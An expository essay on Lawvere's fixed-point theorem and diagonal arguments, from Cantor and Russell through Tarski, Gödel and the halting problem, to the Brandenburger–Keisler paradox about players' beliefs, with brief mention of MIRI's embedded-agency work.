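# Lawvere's fixed-point theorem in logic, game theory and the theory of embedded agents

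## Diagonal arguments and the two fields that use them

A diagonal argument is a proof that a list leaves something out. It applies each item of the list to itself and alters the results to build an item that the list lacks. Georg Cantor published the best-known example in 1891 to show that infinite sets come in different sizes, though the entry *diagonal argument* in nLab, an online encyclopedia of category theory, credits Paul du Bois-Reymond with anticipating him in the 1870s. Bertrand Russell then used the same pattern against the set theory of his day. Kurt Gödel and Alfred Tarski used it to find limits on proof and truth in formal theories, and Alan Turing used it to show that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* (Lawvere 1969, reprinted 2006) brought the arguments of Cantor, Russell, Gödel and Tarski under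 a single theorem.

Researchers have since applied that theorem far outside logic. Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, applied it to a paradox about what two players in a game believe about each other. Some years later, researchers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, used it to ask what a world full of agents can contain.

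### Cantor's table and Russell's set

Cantor's argument fits into a table with three rows and three columns.

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| Row 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | **0** |

The bold cells on the diagonal are 0, 1, 0. Swapping each 0 for a 1 and each 1 for a 0 gives the new row 1, 0, 1. This row differs from row 0 in column 0, from row 1 in column 1, and from row 2 in column 2, so it matches none of them.

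A three-row table must omit some rows, since there are eight ways to fill three cells, but the recipe produces a missing row for a table of any size. Suppose someone adds the missing row 1, 0, 1 as row 3, with a new column 3 to keep the table square. The diagonal now has a fourth cell, and flipping the diagonal produces a row that differs from row 3 in column 3. As Higuchi (2025) points out in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, a larger table never helps, because each added row brings its own diagonal cell.

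Cantor's theorem implies that no list can contain every set of natural numbers. Take any list S₀, S₁, S₂, … of such sets, and make an infinite table with a 1 in row m and column n if n belongs to Sₘ, and a 0 if it does not. Flipping each entry on the diagonal gives the row for the set G of all numbers n that do not belong to Sₙ. If the list begins with the even numbers, the primes and the squares, then G leaves out 0, which is even, and contains 1, which is not prime, and 2, which is not a square. G differs from every Sₘ on whether it contains m, so G is not on the list.

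Yanofsky works through this case in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, which also includes a translation of Cantor's own text on the real numbers from 0 to 1. Cantor supposed that a function φ(x, z) could produce, as z varied, every function that assigns 0 or 1 to each of those numbers. He then took a function g, with values 0 and 1, that differs from φ(x, x) at every x. No choice of z produces g, because g(x) and φ(x, z) differ at x = z. Cantor concluded more generally that for every set there is a larger one.

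Yanofsky observes that the proof still works if one takes a cell from each column in a pattern other than the diagonal, provided that the pattern touches every row. In the table above, one such pattern takes column 0 from row 1, column 1 from row 2 and column 2 from row 0. All three cells hold a 1, and flipping them gives 0, 0, 0, which is also missing from the rows of the table. Yanofsky asked whether self-reference then plays any real part in these proofs, but left the question open.

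Russell's paradox uses the same table, with sets labelling both the rows and the columns. The entry in row t and column s is 1 if the set s is a member of the set t, and 0 otherwise. The diagonal then records which sets are members of themselves, and flipping it gives the collection R of sets that are not. If R is a set, it has its own row and column, and the entry where they meet leads to a contradiction, because R is a member of itself exactly when it is not.

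Cantor's contradiction ruled out only the supposed list, but Russell's refuted a principle of the set theory of his time, that any condition defines a set. The condition "is not a member of itself" would define a set R that both is and is not a member of itself. Set theorists replaced the principle with a rule that, as Higuchi explains, lets a condition only pick out a subset of a set that already exists. Yanofsky likens R to a village whose barber shaves exactly the people who do not shave themselves. Neither can exist, although people seem to find this harder to accept for the set. Lawvere remarked in 2006 that many had found it hard to understand how Russell could rename Cantor's theorem a paradox.

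### Maps, fixed points and categories

A map from a set A to a set B assigns one element of B to each element of A. Row 0 of the three-by-three table is a map from {0, 1, 2} to {0, 1} that sends 0 to 0, 1 to 1 and 2 to 1. This map is a surjection, meaning that it reaches every element of B. No map from {0, 1} to {0, 1, 2} is a surjection, since two inputs can reach at most two of the three outputs.

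The function space B^A is the collection of all permitted maps from A to B. If A and B are both {0, 1} and every map is permitted, it has four elements, which Higuchi writes as 00, 01, 10 and 11 after their values at 0 and at 1. A square table with rows and columns from A and entries from B amounts to a map from A to B^A that sends each row's label to that row's contents. Higuchi gives a two-by-two example in which the entry in row a and column x is 0 if a = x and 1 otherwise. The rows are 01 and 10. The diagonal is 00, and flipping each entry gives 11, one of the two maps missing from the table. In these terms, Cantor's theorem is that no map from a set A to {0, 1}^A is surjective.

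A fixed point of a map g from a set to itself is a value v such that g(v) = v. *Fixed Points and Diagonal Arguments* (Milewski, 2019) gives two examples. Negation, which swaps true and false, has no fixed point, while the map that sends both values to true has one, which is true. Flipping the diagonal works because negation changes every value, and any other map without a fixed point would also work.

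This is why the liar paradox, the puzzle of the sentence "This sentence is false", remains even if we add a third truth value, "meaningless", for sentences that are neither true nor false. Yanofsky shows this with the map that sends true to false and sends both false and meaningless to true. The map changes all three values, and the corresponding sentence, "This sentence is false or meaningless", is as troublesome as the original.

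Every set with two or more elements has a map to itself with no fixed point. Choose two of the elements, send the first to the second, and send everything else to the first. The diagonal argument therefore nearly always succeeds for bare sets. It can fail when only some maps are allowed, such as the continuous ones. A map is continuous if its output changes as little as one likes, provided that the input changes little enough. On [0, 1], the set of numbers from 0 to 1, the map that sends 0 to 1 and every other number to 0 has no fixed point, but it is not continuous. The map that sends x to 1 − x is continuous, and although it resembles negation, it has a fixed point at 1/2. Every continuous map from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point, because its graph cannot cross the unit square from left to right without meeting the line y = x. Continuity is also defined for maps between topological spaces,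 which are sets with enough added structure to determine which maps between them are continuous.

Category theory handles all such restrictions in one framework. A category consists of objects and arrows between them. An arrow from A to B and an arrow from B to C compose into an arrow from A to C. How a longer chain is grouped does not affect the result. Each object also has an identity arrow, which leaves any arrow it is composed with unchanged. Sets and all the maps between them form a category, as do topological spaces and the continuous maps between them.

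Products and points also carry over from sets to other categories. For sets, the product A × B is the set of pairs (a, b) with a in A and b in B. The nine cells of the first table are the product of {0, 1, 2} with itself, and the map that sends x to (x, x) traces out the diagonal. A point of an object A is an arrow into A from a terminal object, which is an object that receives exactly one arrow from every object. In the category of sets, any one-element set is terminal, and an arrow out of it picks a single element, so {0, 1, 2} has three points. In other categories, an object can have fewer points than elements. Higuchi takes a set of three elements with a symmetry that swaps two of them and fixes the third, and permits only maps that respect the symmetry. This object has only one point, the arrow that picks the fixed element.

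### Players' beliefs and agents inside their world

Yanofsky draws from Cantor's theorem the general lesson that a set of things cannot describe all of its own properties unless the properties are trivial. Game theorists and AI researchers have both had reason to want sets that come close to describing all of theirs.

Game theory studies situations in which each participant's outcome depends on everyone's choices. Epistemic game theory adds the players' beliefs about what the others will do and what they are thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), it took shape as a research programme in the 1980s in response to a long effort to refine the Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The encyclopedia's first example is a game in which Ann picks up or down while Bob picks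 left or right. Each gets 1 if they pick up and left or down and right, and otherwise each gets 0. Ann does best to go up if she expects Bob to go left. But Bob's choice depends on what he expects of her, so she has to consider his beliefs about her, including his beliefs about her beliefs. A model of the game can represent this with a set of possible states for each player, where each state includes beliefs about the other player's states. Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler found a contradiction in one natural version of the requirement that these sets include every belief of a given kind. Abramsky and Zvesper follow them in describing it as a two-person form of Russell's paradox.

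Agent foundations, the theoretical programme that grew up around MIRI, studies idealised agents that are part of the world they act in. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, sets out MIRI's agenda for the programme, which includes realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to logical statements) and how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant explained the underlying difficulty through two characters. Alexei is playing a video game that he sees only through the screen, acts on only through the controller, and can hold entirely in his mind. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, no clear boundary separates her inputs and outputs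 from the rest of it, and she has to reason about herself too.

Agents like Alexei have a good formal theory in Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which models an agent that considers every computable environment. AIXI is not itself computable, so it does not appear in any of the environments it considers. Demski and Garrabrant wanted an equally clear theory for Emmy. One difficulty is that a diagonal argument may limit how completely she could model herself. Garrabrant had already posed a related mathematical question in *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (2017), which asks whether there is a topological space X with a continuous surjection from X onto the space of continuous maps from X to [0, 1]. Such a surjection would give a table whose rows include every continuous map from X to [0, 1].

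MIRI no longer houses this work. It began scaling back its alignment research in late 2020 and turned towards communications and governance in 2023 (MIRI, 2024). In mid-2024 it parted with the Agent Foundations team after considering and rejecting the option of sponsoring it as an independent group, according to a statement that readers quoted under MIRI's June 2024 newsletter. That August, Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month.

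Abramsky and Zvesper, computer scientists at Oxford, wanted to know why a paradox in game theory took the form it did. Garrabrant wanted a mathematical setting for agents that observe one another and act. Both projects used Lawvere's fixed-point theorem. What does the theorem prove, and under what conditions? How much did each field gain from it that an ordinary diagonal argument could not have provided? Did the shared mathematics lead people in one field to the work of the other?

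## Lawvere's theorem: statement, proof and conditions

Lawvere's theorem concerns tables whose rows and columns have the same labels. If A is the object of labels and B the object of entries, such a table is a map f from A to the function space B^A. The theorem is that if f is point-surjective, then every permitted map from B to itself has a fixed point. Cantor's theorem follows, because negation has no fixed point.

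Lawvere proved this for any cartesian closed category, which is a category with a terminal object and, for every two objects, a product and a function space. A correspondence matches each arrow from X × A to B with exactly one arrow from X to the function space B^A. For sets, an arrow from X × A to B is a table with a row for each element of X and a column for each element of A, and the matching arrow from X to B^A sends each element of X to its whole row. When X is the terminal object, the correspondence matches each point of B^A with an arrow from A to B. So f is point-surjective if, for every arrow h from A to B, f sends some point p of A to the point of B^A that matches h.

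### The proof

Suppose f is point-surjective, and let g be any map from B to itself. Let E(a, x) be the entry in row a and column x.

1. Read down the diagonal, which gives the map d(x) = E(x, x).
2. Alter each entry with g, which gives the map h(x) = g(E(x, x)).
3. Find a row p that is the same as h, so that E(p, x) = h(x) for every x. Point-surjectivity guarantees that there is one.
4. Apply row p to its own label by setting x = p. This gives E(p, p) = h(p).
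5. By the definition of h, h(p) = g(E(p, p)). So E(p, p) = g(E(p, p)), and E(p, p) is a fixed point of g.

The map h in line 2 is a permitted map because it chains three arrows: one that copies x to (x, x), one that looks up the entry, and g. Only line 3 uses the hypothesis. The self-application in line 4 makes sense because the rows and columns share their labels.

The impossibility results follow from the contrapositive, which says that if B has a map to itself with no fixed point, then for every A, no map from A to B^A is point-surjective. Lawvere described the diagonal argument as "just the contrapositive of our theorem". The construction is the same, but h is now a row missing from the table.

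For sets with no added structure, only the contrapositive of the theorem is useful. Higuchi shows that a table can contain every function from A to B as a row only if A is not empty and B has exactly one element. That element is then the fixed point of the only map from B to itself. The theorem produces interesting fixed points only in settings that exclude some maps.

In one of Higuchi's examples, A and B are both the collection of all sets of natural numbers. The permitted maps are those in which each output number depends on finitely many input numbers and adding to the input never removes anything from the output. Every such map can be written as a list of instructions of the form "once the input contains all of these numbers, output n", and numbering the possible instructions turns the list into a set of numbers. In Higuchi's numbering, 14 stands for "always output 4" and 98 for "output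 7 once the input contains both 1 and 2". The set {14, 98} therefore describes a map that sends {1} to {4} and {1, 2} to {4, 7}.

Every permitted map has a set of numbers that describes it, so the hypothesis holds and every permitted map has a fixed point. For example, the map that adds 1 to each number in its input and then inserts 0 into the result has the set of all natural numbers as its fixed point. The map that sends each set to its complement has no fixed point, but it is not permitted, because inserting a number into the input removes it from the output.

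### What the hypothesis requires

Lawvere's theorem can fail if the rows only come close to every permitted map. Category theory usually replaces surjections with epimorphisms, where an epimorphism is an arrow e such that any two arrows that agree after e are equal. nLab's entry *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* shows that an epimorphism is not enough here. Let A be the natural numbers and B the circle, so that a map from A to B is an infinite sequence of points on the circle. Some countable list of these sequences has members arbitrarily close to every sequence. The list gives an epimorphism from A to B^A in a suitable category of topological spaces, because a continuous map's values on the list determine its values everywhere else. But a quarter-turn of the circle has no fixed point, so the theorem's conclusion fails.

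Two recent preprints leave out the hypothesis. *A 2-Categorical Bridge Between Henkin Constructions and Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) states the theorem for any cartesian closed category with an evaluation map, which every such category has. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) states it for any map from X to X^X. Both statements are false. Sets form a cartesian closed category, and there is a map from {0, 1} to its function space that sends both elements to the identity map, but negation on {0, 1} has no fixed point.

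The category also needs only finite products, meaning a terminal object and a product for every two objects, because the proof does not use B^A once it has the table E. Lawvere first derived this version by embedding the category in a cartesian closed one. He then called that proof "somewhat ridiculous", since the direct argument is just as short.

Lawvere also noticed that row p and h can be different arrows as long as they agree at every point of A, because line 4 compares them at a single point. He called a map f that meets this looser condition weakly point-surjective. The difference matters in categories where an object has few points. The earlier three-element set with a symmetry that swaps two elements has only one point, the element that stays fixed. Higuchi compares two maps from this set to {0, 1}. One sends everything to 0, and the other sends the fixed element to 0 and the swapped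 pair to 1. They agree at the only point but are different arrows.

### Tarski's theorem

Tarski's theorem is that no consistent theory of arithmetic can define truth for all of its own sentences. Such a theory is about numbers, so it can refer to sentences only through a code that gives each one a number. Gödel numbered the symbols and used those numbers as the exponents of successive primes. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Recasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as Gödelian Incomputability*, give the example of the sentence 0 = 0. If 0 is numbered 6 and the equals sign 5, the sentence's code is 2⁶ × 3⁵ × 5⁶, which is 243,000,000. Every number has only one prime factorisation, so one can recover the sentence from its code.

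Lawvere turned the theory into a category with finite products:

- A is the object of numbers, and its points are the theory's constant terms, such as 0 and 1 + 1.
- B is the object of truth values, and its points are sentences. Two sentences count as the same point if the theory proves them equivalent.
- An arrow from A to B is a formula with one free variable, such as "x is even", again up to provable equivalence.
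- The fixed-point-free map is negation. If some sentence were the same point as its own negation, the theory would prove the two equivalent and would be inconsistent.

Suppose that the theory has a formula True such that, for every sentence S with code s, the theory proves that True(s) is equivalent to S. Suppose also that it has a term sub(c, x) that gives the code of the sentence φ(x) when c is the code of a formula φ. Define a table by E(c, x) = True(sub(c, x)). If c is the code of φ, the entry in row c and column x is equivalent to φ(x) for every constant x. So every formula with one free variable has a row, and the table is weakly point-surjective. By Lawvere's theorem, negation then has a fixed point, which is impossible in a consistent theory, so the theory is inconsistent.

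The proof constructs a version of the liar sentence. Negating the diagonal gives the formula h(x) = not True(sub(x, x)). Let p be its code, and let L be the sentence h(p). Then sub(p, p) is the code of L, so L is equivalent to the negation of True applied to L's code. But the assumption about True makes L equivalent to True applied to L's code, which is a contradiction. As Higuchi notes, the proof does not rule out a truth predicate for part of the language, or one that belongs to a stronger theory.

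Lawvere obtained Gödel's first incompleteness theorem from the same result. Suppose that a formula Pr represents provability, meaning that the theory proves Pr(s) exactly when it proves S. Suppose too that the theory is complete, so that it proves or refutes every sentence. If it proves S, it also proves Pr(s), so the two are equivalent. If it does not prove S, it does not prove Pr(s) either, so it refutes both, and they are again equivalent. Pr would then define truth, which is impossible if the theory is consistent. A consistent theory that can represent substitution and provability in this way is therefore incomplete.

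### The halting problem

Turing's theorem is that no program can decide, for every program e and every input x, whether e halts on x. A is the set of natural numbers, which serve both as inputs and as the numbers of programs, and B is {0, 1}. The permitted maps are the total computable ones, meaning those that some program computes on every input. Negation, which sends b to 1 − b, is computable and has no fixed point, so by Lawvere's theorem no total computable table E has every total computable map from A to B among its rows.

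A program H that decided halting would make such a table possible. To compute E(e, x), we use H to check whether program e halts on x. If it does, we run it and output 1 if the result is 1. In all other cases, we output 0. This procedure always finishes, so E is total and computable. If program e computes a total map from A to {0, 1}, row e is that map. The table would have every permitted row, so H cannot exist.

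Without H, one can still build a table by running program e on input x, but some entries are blank because some programs never stop. There is a program p that takes an input x, runs program x on it, and swaps 0 and 1 in the result. Given its own number, p keeps running itself on that number and never stops, so the entry E(p, p) is blank. Swapping 0 and 1 leaves a blank unchanged, so the blank acts as a fixed point. Higuchi therefore attributes the contradiction to the supposed halting test, not to the existence of a program that can run every other program.

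Yanofsky takes H as the table. He alters its diagonal with a map that sends 0 to 1 and has no value at 1, so the resulting program runs forever whenever H outputs 1. This program halts on its own number exactly when H outputs 0, which is the correct output for a program that does not halt.

### Yanofsky's list and his version without categories

Yanofsky wrote his 2003 paper for readers who do not know category theory. He used sets in place of objects and functions in place of arrows, and called a function representable if it is a row of the table. Many of his applications require only choosing a table and a way to alter its entries.

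| Result | Entry in row a and column x | Alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Grelling's paradox | Whether adjective a describes adjective x | Swap yes and no |
| Richard's paradox | Digit x of the number that sentence a defines | Replace digit i with 9 − i |
| A language that no Turing machine recognises | Whether machine a accepts word x | Swap yes and no |
| Gödel's first incompleteness theorem | Formula a applied to the code of formula x | Replace sentence P with "P has no proof" |
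| Kleene's recursion theorem | The program whose number program a outputs on input x | Replace program n with program h(n) |

An adjective is "heterological" if it does not describe itself, as "monosyllabic" does not. Grelling's paradox arises when we ask whether "heterological" is heterological. Richard's paradox is about sentences that define numbers between 0 and 1. If we list these sentences and change each digit on the diagonal of the numbers they define, we get a number that no sentence on the list defines, although the sentence describing this construction seems to define it.

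In the last two rows of the table, the fixed point is the desired result. Kleene's recursion theorem states that for any total computable rule h that turns programs into programs, some program n computes the same function as program h(n). If h(n) is a program that outputs the number n on every input, the fixed point is a program that outputs its own number. Yanofsky says this is the principle behind John von Neumann's self-reproducing machines.

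The same theorem proves Rice's theorem, that no program can decide a property of what programs compute unless all programs have it or none do. If a program could decide such a property, h could replace every program that has the property with one that lacks it, and vice versa. No program would then compute the same function as its replacement.

Yanofsky also covers Rosser's strengthening of Gödel's theorem and a result about what computers could do efficiently with an oracle. He then discusses sentences discovered by Rohit Parikh, each equivalent to the statement that it has no proof shorter than some large number n. In a consistent theory, such a sentence has only long proofs, but there is a short proof that it is provable.

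Two of Yanofsky's derivations have a gap. For Gödel's theorem, he treats provably equivalent formulas as one, but equivalent formulas have different codes. Higuchi points out that if θ and η are equivalent and θ has code n, then the formula "x = n" is true of θ's code and false of η's. The entry in the table then depends on which formula one picks. Livson and Prokopenko give a similar warning about operations on classes of equivalent formulas. The derivation of Kleene's theorem has the same problem, because h may turn two programs that compute the same function into programs that compute different functions.

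We can close the gap by keeping equivalent formulas, or equivalent programs, distinct. Line 3 of the proof then requires only that E(p, x) and h(x) be provably equivalent formulas or programs that compute the same function. Lines 4 and 5 still hold and give a fixed point in the same looser sense. Higuchi's example is the rule that sends each program n to program n + 1. No number equals its successor, so the rule has no exact fixed point, but some program n computes the same function as program n + 1. Lawvere's own proof of Tarski's theorem avoids this difficulty because the only alteration it uses is negation, and equivalent sentences have equivalent negations.

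### How far the conditions can go

Yanofsky noticed that, for a given g, the proof uses only one row, the row for the map constructed in line 2. Roberts assumes only this row in his statement of the theorem in *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument* (2023). If some row a₀ agrees with the altered diagonal at every point, then E(a₀, a₀) is a fixed point of g.

Roberts then observed that, in place of the product A × A, the proof needs only a way to combine two objects into one and a copying arrow, compatible with the other arrows, from each object to its combination with itself. The proof does not use a product's projections, the arrows that send (a, b) to a and to b, or the fact that (A × B) × C and A × (B × C) are essentially the same. It also uses nothing special about the terminal object, so arrows from any fixed object t can serve as points. Abramsky and Zvesper had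 already remarked in a footnote that less than a product would do.

This version covers cases that Lawvere's does not. Roberts considers countably infinite sets and permits only finite-to-one maps, which send finitely many elements to each value. This excludes the map that sends (a, b) to a, since infinitely many pairs share the same first element. Pairs therefore do not form a product in this category, at least not with the usual projections. But the map that sends x to (x, x) is permitted, so the diagonal argument still works. For any permitted table E of natural numbers, the map that sends x to E(x, x) + 1 is finite-to-one and differs from each row at that row's diagonal entry.

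"Substructural" in Roberts's title refers to logics that limit how one may use an assumption. Ordinary logic lets one ignore an assumption, change the order of assumptions, or use an assumption twice. Roberts's conditions correspond to a logic that allows only the last of these. The diagonal argument uses x as both row and column, so it must copy x, but it does not need the other two permissions. Higuchi adds that the proof does not apply to a theory that can combine objects but has no suitable way to copy them.

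Roberts also compared Lawvere's version with Yanofsky's and found that Yanofsky's only appears to be less general. Lawvere's theorem depends only on what arrows do to points, so one can replace each object with the set of its points, and each arrow with its effect on them, without changing whether the theorem applies. The result is a category of sets in which only some functions count as arrows. Yanofsky had this setting in mind when he warned that his sets carry extra structure that the functions must respect. Someone who keeps track of which functions are permitted can therefore do without category theory.

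### How much the theorem unifies

If these results share only a five-line argument, the unification may be superficial. The hard part of Gödel's theorem is numbering the formulas and proofs and showing that arithmetic can represent substitution and provability. nLab's entry *incompleteness theorem* calls the encoding of provability the "technical core" of Gödel's work and the diagonal argument its "punchline". In Lawvere's framework, this hard part is needed to establish the hypothesis of his theorem. Higuchi also places the mathematical substance of the logical applications in the steps that the theorem leaves out.

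Weakening the conditions makes the objection more serious, because it brings the assumption closer to the conclusion. In Roberts's statement, a single row already determines the fixed point. He says of a related version, in which one map picks out the right row for every g, that the distance between what it assumes and what it proves "does not seem like much".

Some close relatives of these results also need more than Lawvere's theorem. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent theory of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. nLab lists this among the applications of Lawvere's theorem, but Lawvere wrote in an appendix that an extension to the second theorem might require a specific relation between formulas and their numbers. Higuchi also holds that it takes further arguments. This seems right, because getting from an unprovable sentence to the unprovability of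 consistency requires showing that the theory can carry out part of the reasoning about its own proofs, and no choice of A, B and g provides that.

But brevity alone is a weak complaint. Roberts quotes the mathematician Mikhail Gromov, who gave his own treatment of Gödel's theorem and commented that the "childish simplicity" of the proof does not undermine its significance. A better reply is that the theorem gives a condition that any complete table must meet. If every permitted map from A to B appears as a row, then every permitted map from B to itself must have a fixed point. One can meet this condition by permitting fewer maps, as in the example with sets of instructions, or by adding a value to B, such as the blank for a computation that never ends.

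In an appendix, Lawvere uses the common form to compare Tarski's theorem with Gödel's first theorem. He considers a table in which the entry for formula φ and number x is a sentence that has to match φ(x) only when both sentences belong to a chosen collection. Arithmetic can meet this requirement if the collection contains just the sentences that the theory proves or refutes, but no consistent theory can meet it if the collection contains every sentence. The two collections would be the same in a complete theory, so a consistent theory that meets the weaker requirement cannot be complete. Coding is still needed to show that the weaker requirement can be met.

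Recent attempts to extend Lawvere's argument to new fields show how much it depends on its hypothesis. Livson and Prokopenko relate Gödel's theorem to Arrow's theorem on voting. Arrow proved that a ranked voting method meeting two fairness conditions either sometimes fails to produce a result or has a dictator, a voter whose strict preferences always prevail. Livson and Prokopenko treat the result of an election as a code for the ballots, much as a Gödel number is a code for a formula. Unlike a Gödel number, however, an election result does not determine what it encodes. To cover both cases, they build a new framework of codes and ways of applying them, and show that each theorem amounts to the absence of a certain kind of expression. The similarity they found is real, but it depends on that framework and does not follow from Lawvere's theorem alone.

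*Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* (2026) applies the theorem to machines with a time limit. Simulating a machine takes longer than running it, so a machine cannot simulate itself within its own limit. The preprint presents this as an instance of Lawvere's theorem, on the grounds that the machine's states cannot cover all the functions on those states. That is true, but a machine only has to reproduce one function to simulate itself. The result depends mainly on a separate premise, that simulation takes extra time.

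Yanofsky closed his paper with a list of results that might fit his scheme. One was a paradox he took from Brandenburger, in which Ann thinks Bob is convinced that she considers one of his beliefs about her false. A table for this case would naturally have Ann's states as rows and Bob's as columns, so it would have no obvious diagonal.

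## The Brandenburger–Keisler paradox

Three years after Yanofsky listed the paradox, Brandenburger and Keisler (2006), in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, gave a full account of it. They call a player's strongest belief, the one that implies all of that player's other beliefs, the player's assumption. Their paradox is that the following sentence about Ann and Bob cannot be true:

"Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong."

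Suppose Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. She also believes that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. Since she does believe it is wrong, she thinks Bob's assumption about her is right, and therefore does not believe it is wrong.

Now suppose Ann does not believe that Bob's assumption is wrong. She still believes Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. Since she has no such belief, she believes his assumption is wrong, which contradicts the supposition.

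Both halves of the argument rely on Ann having consistent beliefs and knowing what she does and does not believe. Holliday and Pacuit (2016) spell out these requirements in the draft *Beliefs, Propositions, and Definite Descriptions*. They also point out that Bob's part of the sentence is not paradoxical by itself. Ann might be a contrarian who rejects whatever Bob believes, apart from tautologies, and this might be the strongest thing Bob believes about her. The paradox arises only when Ann believes that this is what Bob assumes. The verbal puzzle would work as well with "the strangest proposition that Bob believes" in place of "the strongest", but the theorem that Brandenburger and Keisler prove depends on "strongest".

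### Believing and assuming

A belief structure consists of a set Uₐ of states for Ann, a set U_b of states for Bob, and two relations. Rₐ(x, y) holds if Ann, in state x, considers it possible that Bob is in state y, and R_b(y, x) holds if Bob, in state y, considers it possible that Ann is in state x. A predicate on a set of states is a subset of it. Abramsky and Zvesper give these definitions:

- A state believes a predicate P if every state it considers possible lies in P.
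- A state assumes P if the states it considers possible are exactly those in P.
- A belief structure is assumption-complete for a class of predicates if, for every predicate in the class, some state of the other player assumes it.

Brandenburger and Keisler's own version differs in three ways. They require every state to consider at least one state possible, and each player to have at least one state that rules something out. Their definition of completeness also exempts the empty predicate, which no state could assume under the first requirement.

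A structure with four states shows how believing and assuming differ.

| State | Considers possible |
|---|---|
| a₁ | b₁ |
| a₂ | b₂ |
| b₁ | a₂ |
| b₂ | a₁ |

In state a₁, Ann believes both {b₁} and {b₁, b₂}, because each contains the only state she considers possible. She assumes only {b₁}. In general, a player in a given state can believe many predicates but assumes exactly one.

Every nonempty predicate in this structure has a state that believes it, but no state assumes {b₁, b₂}, because Ann never considers both of Bob's states possible. We could give her a third state in which she does, but Bob would then have seven nonempty predicates to assume and only two states.

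### The impossibility theorem

Adding states never solves this problem if the class contains every predicate, as Brandenburger had already shown in 2003 with Cantor's theorem. One of the two players must have no more states than the other, and so has too few to assume every nonempty set of the other's states.

The 2006 theorem uses a much weaker requirement, which covers only the predicates that a first-order formula can define. A first-order formula combines the relations of the structure with "and", "or", "not", "for every state" and "for some state". If the structure has finitely many relations, there are only countably many such formulas, so an infinite set of states has enough members to assign a different one to each definable predicate. The formulas can contain Rₐ and R_b, so they can describe the players' beliefs. If they could not contain these relations, we could build an assumption-complete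 structure by listing the definable predicates and choosing a state to assume each one.

Completeness must also hold in both directions. If only Ann had to assume every predicate about Bob, giving her one state for each nonempty set of Bob's states would be enough. Brandenburger and Keisler therefore regard the problem as essentially multiplayer.

The proof uses a predicate D on Ann's states that stands for "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong". A state x is in D if, for every state y of Bob's,

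Rₐ(x, y) implies not R_b(y, x).

In state y, Bob assumes the set of Ann's states that he considers possible. His assumption is wrong if Ann's actual state x is not in that set. So x is in D if Bob's assumption is wrong in every state that Ann considers possible for him. Because D refers to Ann's actual state, the proof needs no premise about what she believes about her own beliefs, which a belief structure need not represent.

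The central step is to show that Ann has no state in which she believes that Bob assumes D. Suppose x is such a state.

1. If x is in D, take any state y that Ann considers possible in x. In y, Bob assumes D, so he considers every state in D possible, including x. But then x is not in D.
2. If x is not in D, Ann considers possible some state y in which Bob considers x possible. In y, Bob assumes D, so every state he considers possible is in D, including x. This is again a contradiction.

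The first case relies on Bob considering all the states in D possible, and the second relies on him considering only those states possible. If Bob merely believed D, the first case would fail. In the four-state structure, for example, D contains both a₁ and a₂, since neither considers possible a state that considers it possible. Bob therefore believes D in both of his states, and Ann believes that he does, without contradiction, but he assumes D in neither state.

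The paradox therefore needs "assumes" for Bob. Using "believes" for Ann only makes the result stronger, because if she assumed that Bob assumes D, she would also believe it. So Brandenburger and Keisler prove a version for a language with D and "assumes" but not "believes". They leave open whether a structure could be complete for a language with D and "believes" but not "assumes".

Suppose that a structure is assumption-complete for its own first-order language and that D is not empty. Then some state of Bob's assumes D. The predicate "Bob assumes D" is therefore not empty, so some state of Ann's assumes it and hence believes it. The central step rules this out, so no such structure exists.

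### When the diagonal set is empty

The argument still has to show that D is not empty, since completeness covers only nonempty predicates. Consider a structure in which Ann and Bob have one state each, and each considers the other's state possible. Bob's assumption is right, so D is empty, and the structure is complete. This structure would be a counterexample to the theorem, but Brandenburger and Keisler exclude it by requiring each player to rule something out in some state.

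To show that this requirement is enough, they use three statements:

1. Bob rules out nothing.
2. Ann believes statement 1.
3. Bob believes statement 2.

In a complete structure, Bob has a state in which he assumes the set of all Ann's states, so statement 1 is true in at least one state. Ann therefore has a state in which she assumes statement 1, and statement 2 is true in that state. By the same reasoning, Bob has a state in which statement 3 is true, and Ann has a state x in which she believes statement 3.

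This state x must be in D. If it were not, Ann would consider possible some state y in which Bob considers x possible. Statement 3 would hold in y, so statement 2 would hold in x, and so statement 1 would hold in y. In y, then, Bob would consider all of Ann's states possible while believing statement 2, so statement 2 would hold in all of them. By completeness, Ann rules out nothing in one of these states. She would believe statement 1 in that state, so it would hold in all of Bob's states. Bob would then never rule anything out, contrary to the requirement.

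Abramsky and Zvesper's definition makes this step unnecessary. It also covers the empty predicate, so there must be a state in which Bob assumes D, even if D is empty. There must therefore be states in which a player considers nothing possible and so believes every predicate, including the empty one.

Brandenburger and Keisler say that a structure has a hole at a predicate if the predicate is not empty but no state assumes it. The longer proof also shows that every structure has a hole at one or more of the following: the set of all Ann's states, the set of all Bob's states, statements 1 to 3, D, and "Bob assumes D". They construct an example in which the only hole on the list is at "Bob assumes D", so that predicate cannot be dropped from the list.

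### What follows for game theory

Game theorists use belief structures and logical languages to describe what players think. If the players can use the same tools, the theorem implies that they can think about some statements but cannot assume them, even though the statements are true in some states. Brandenburger and Keisler call this a kind of basic limitation in the analysis of games. The limitation applies to any attempt to give the players every belief that the analyst can express in first-order logic.

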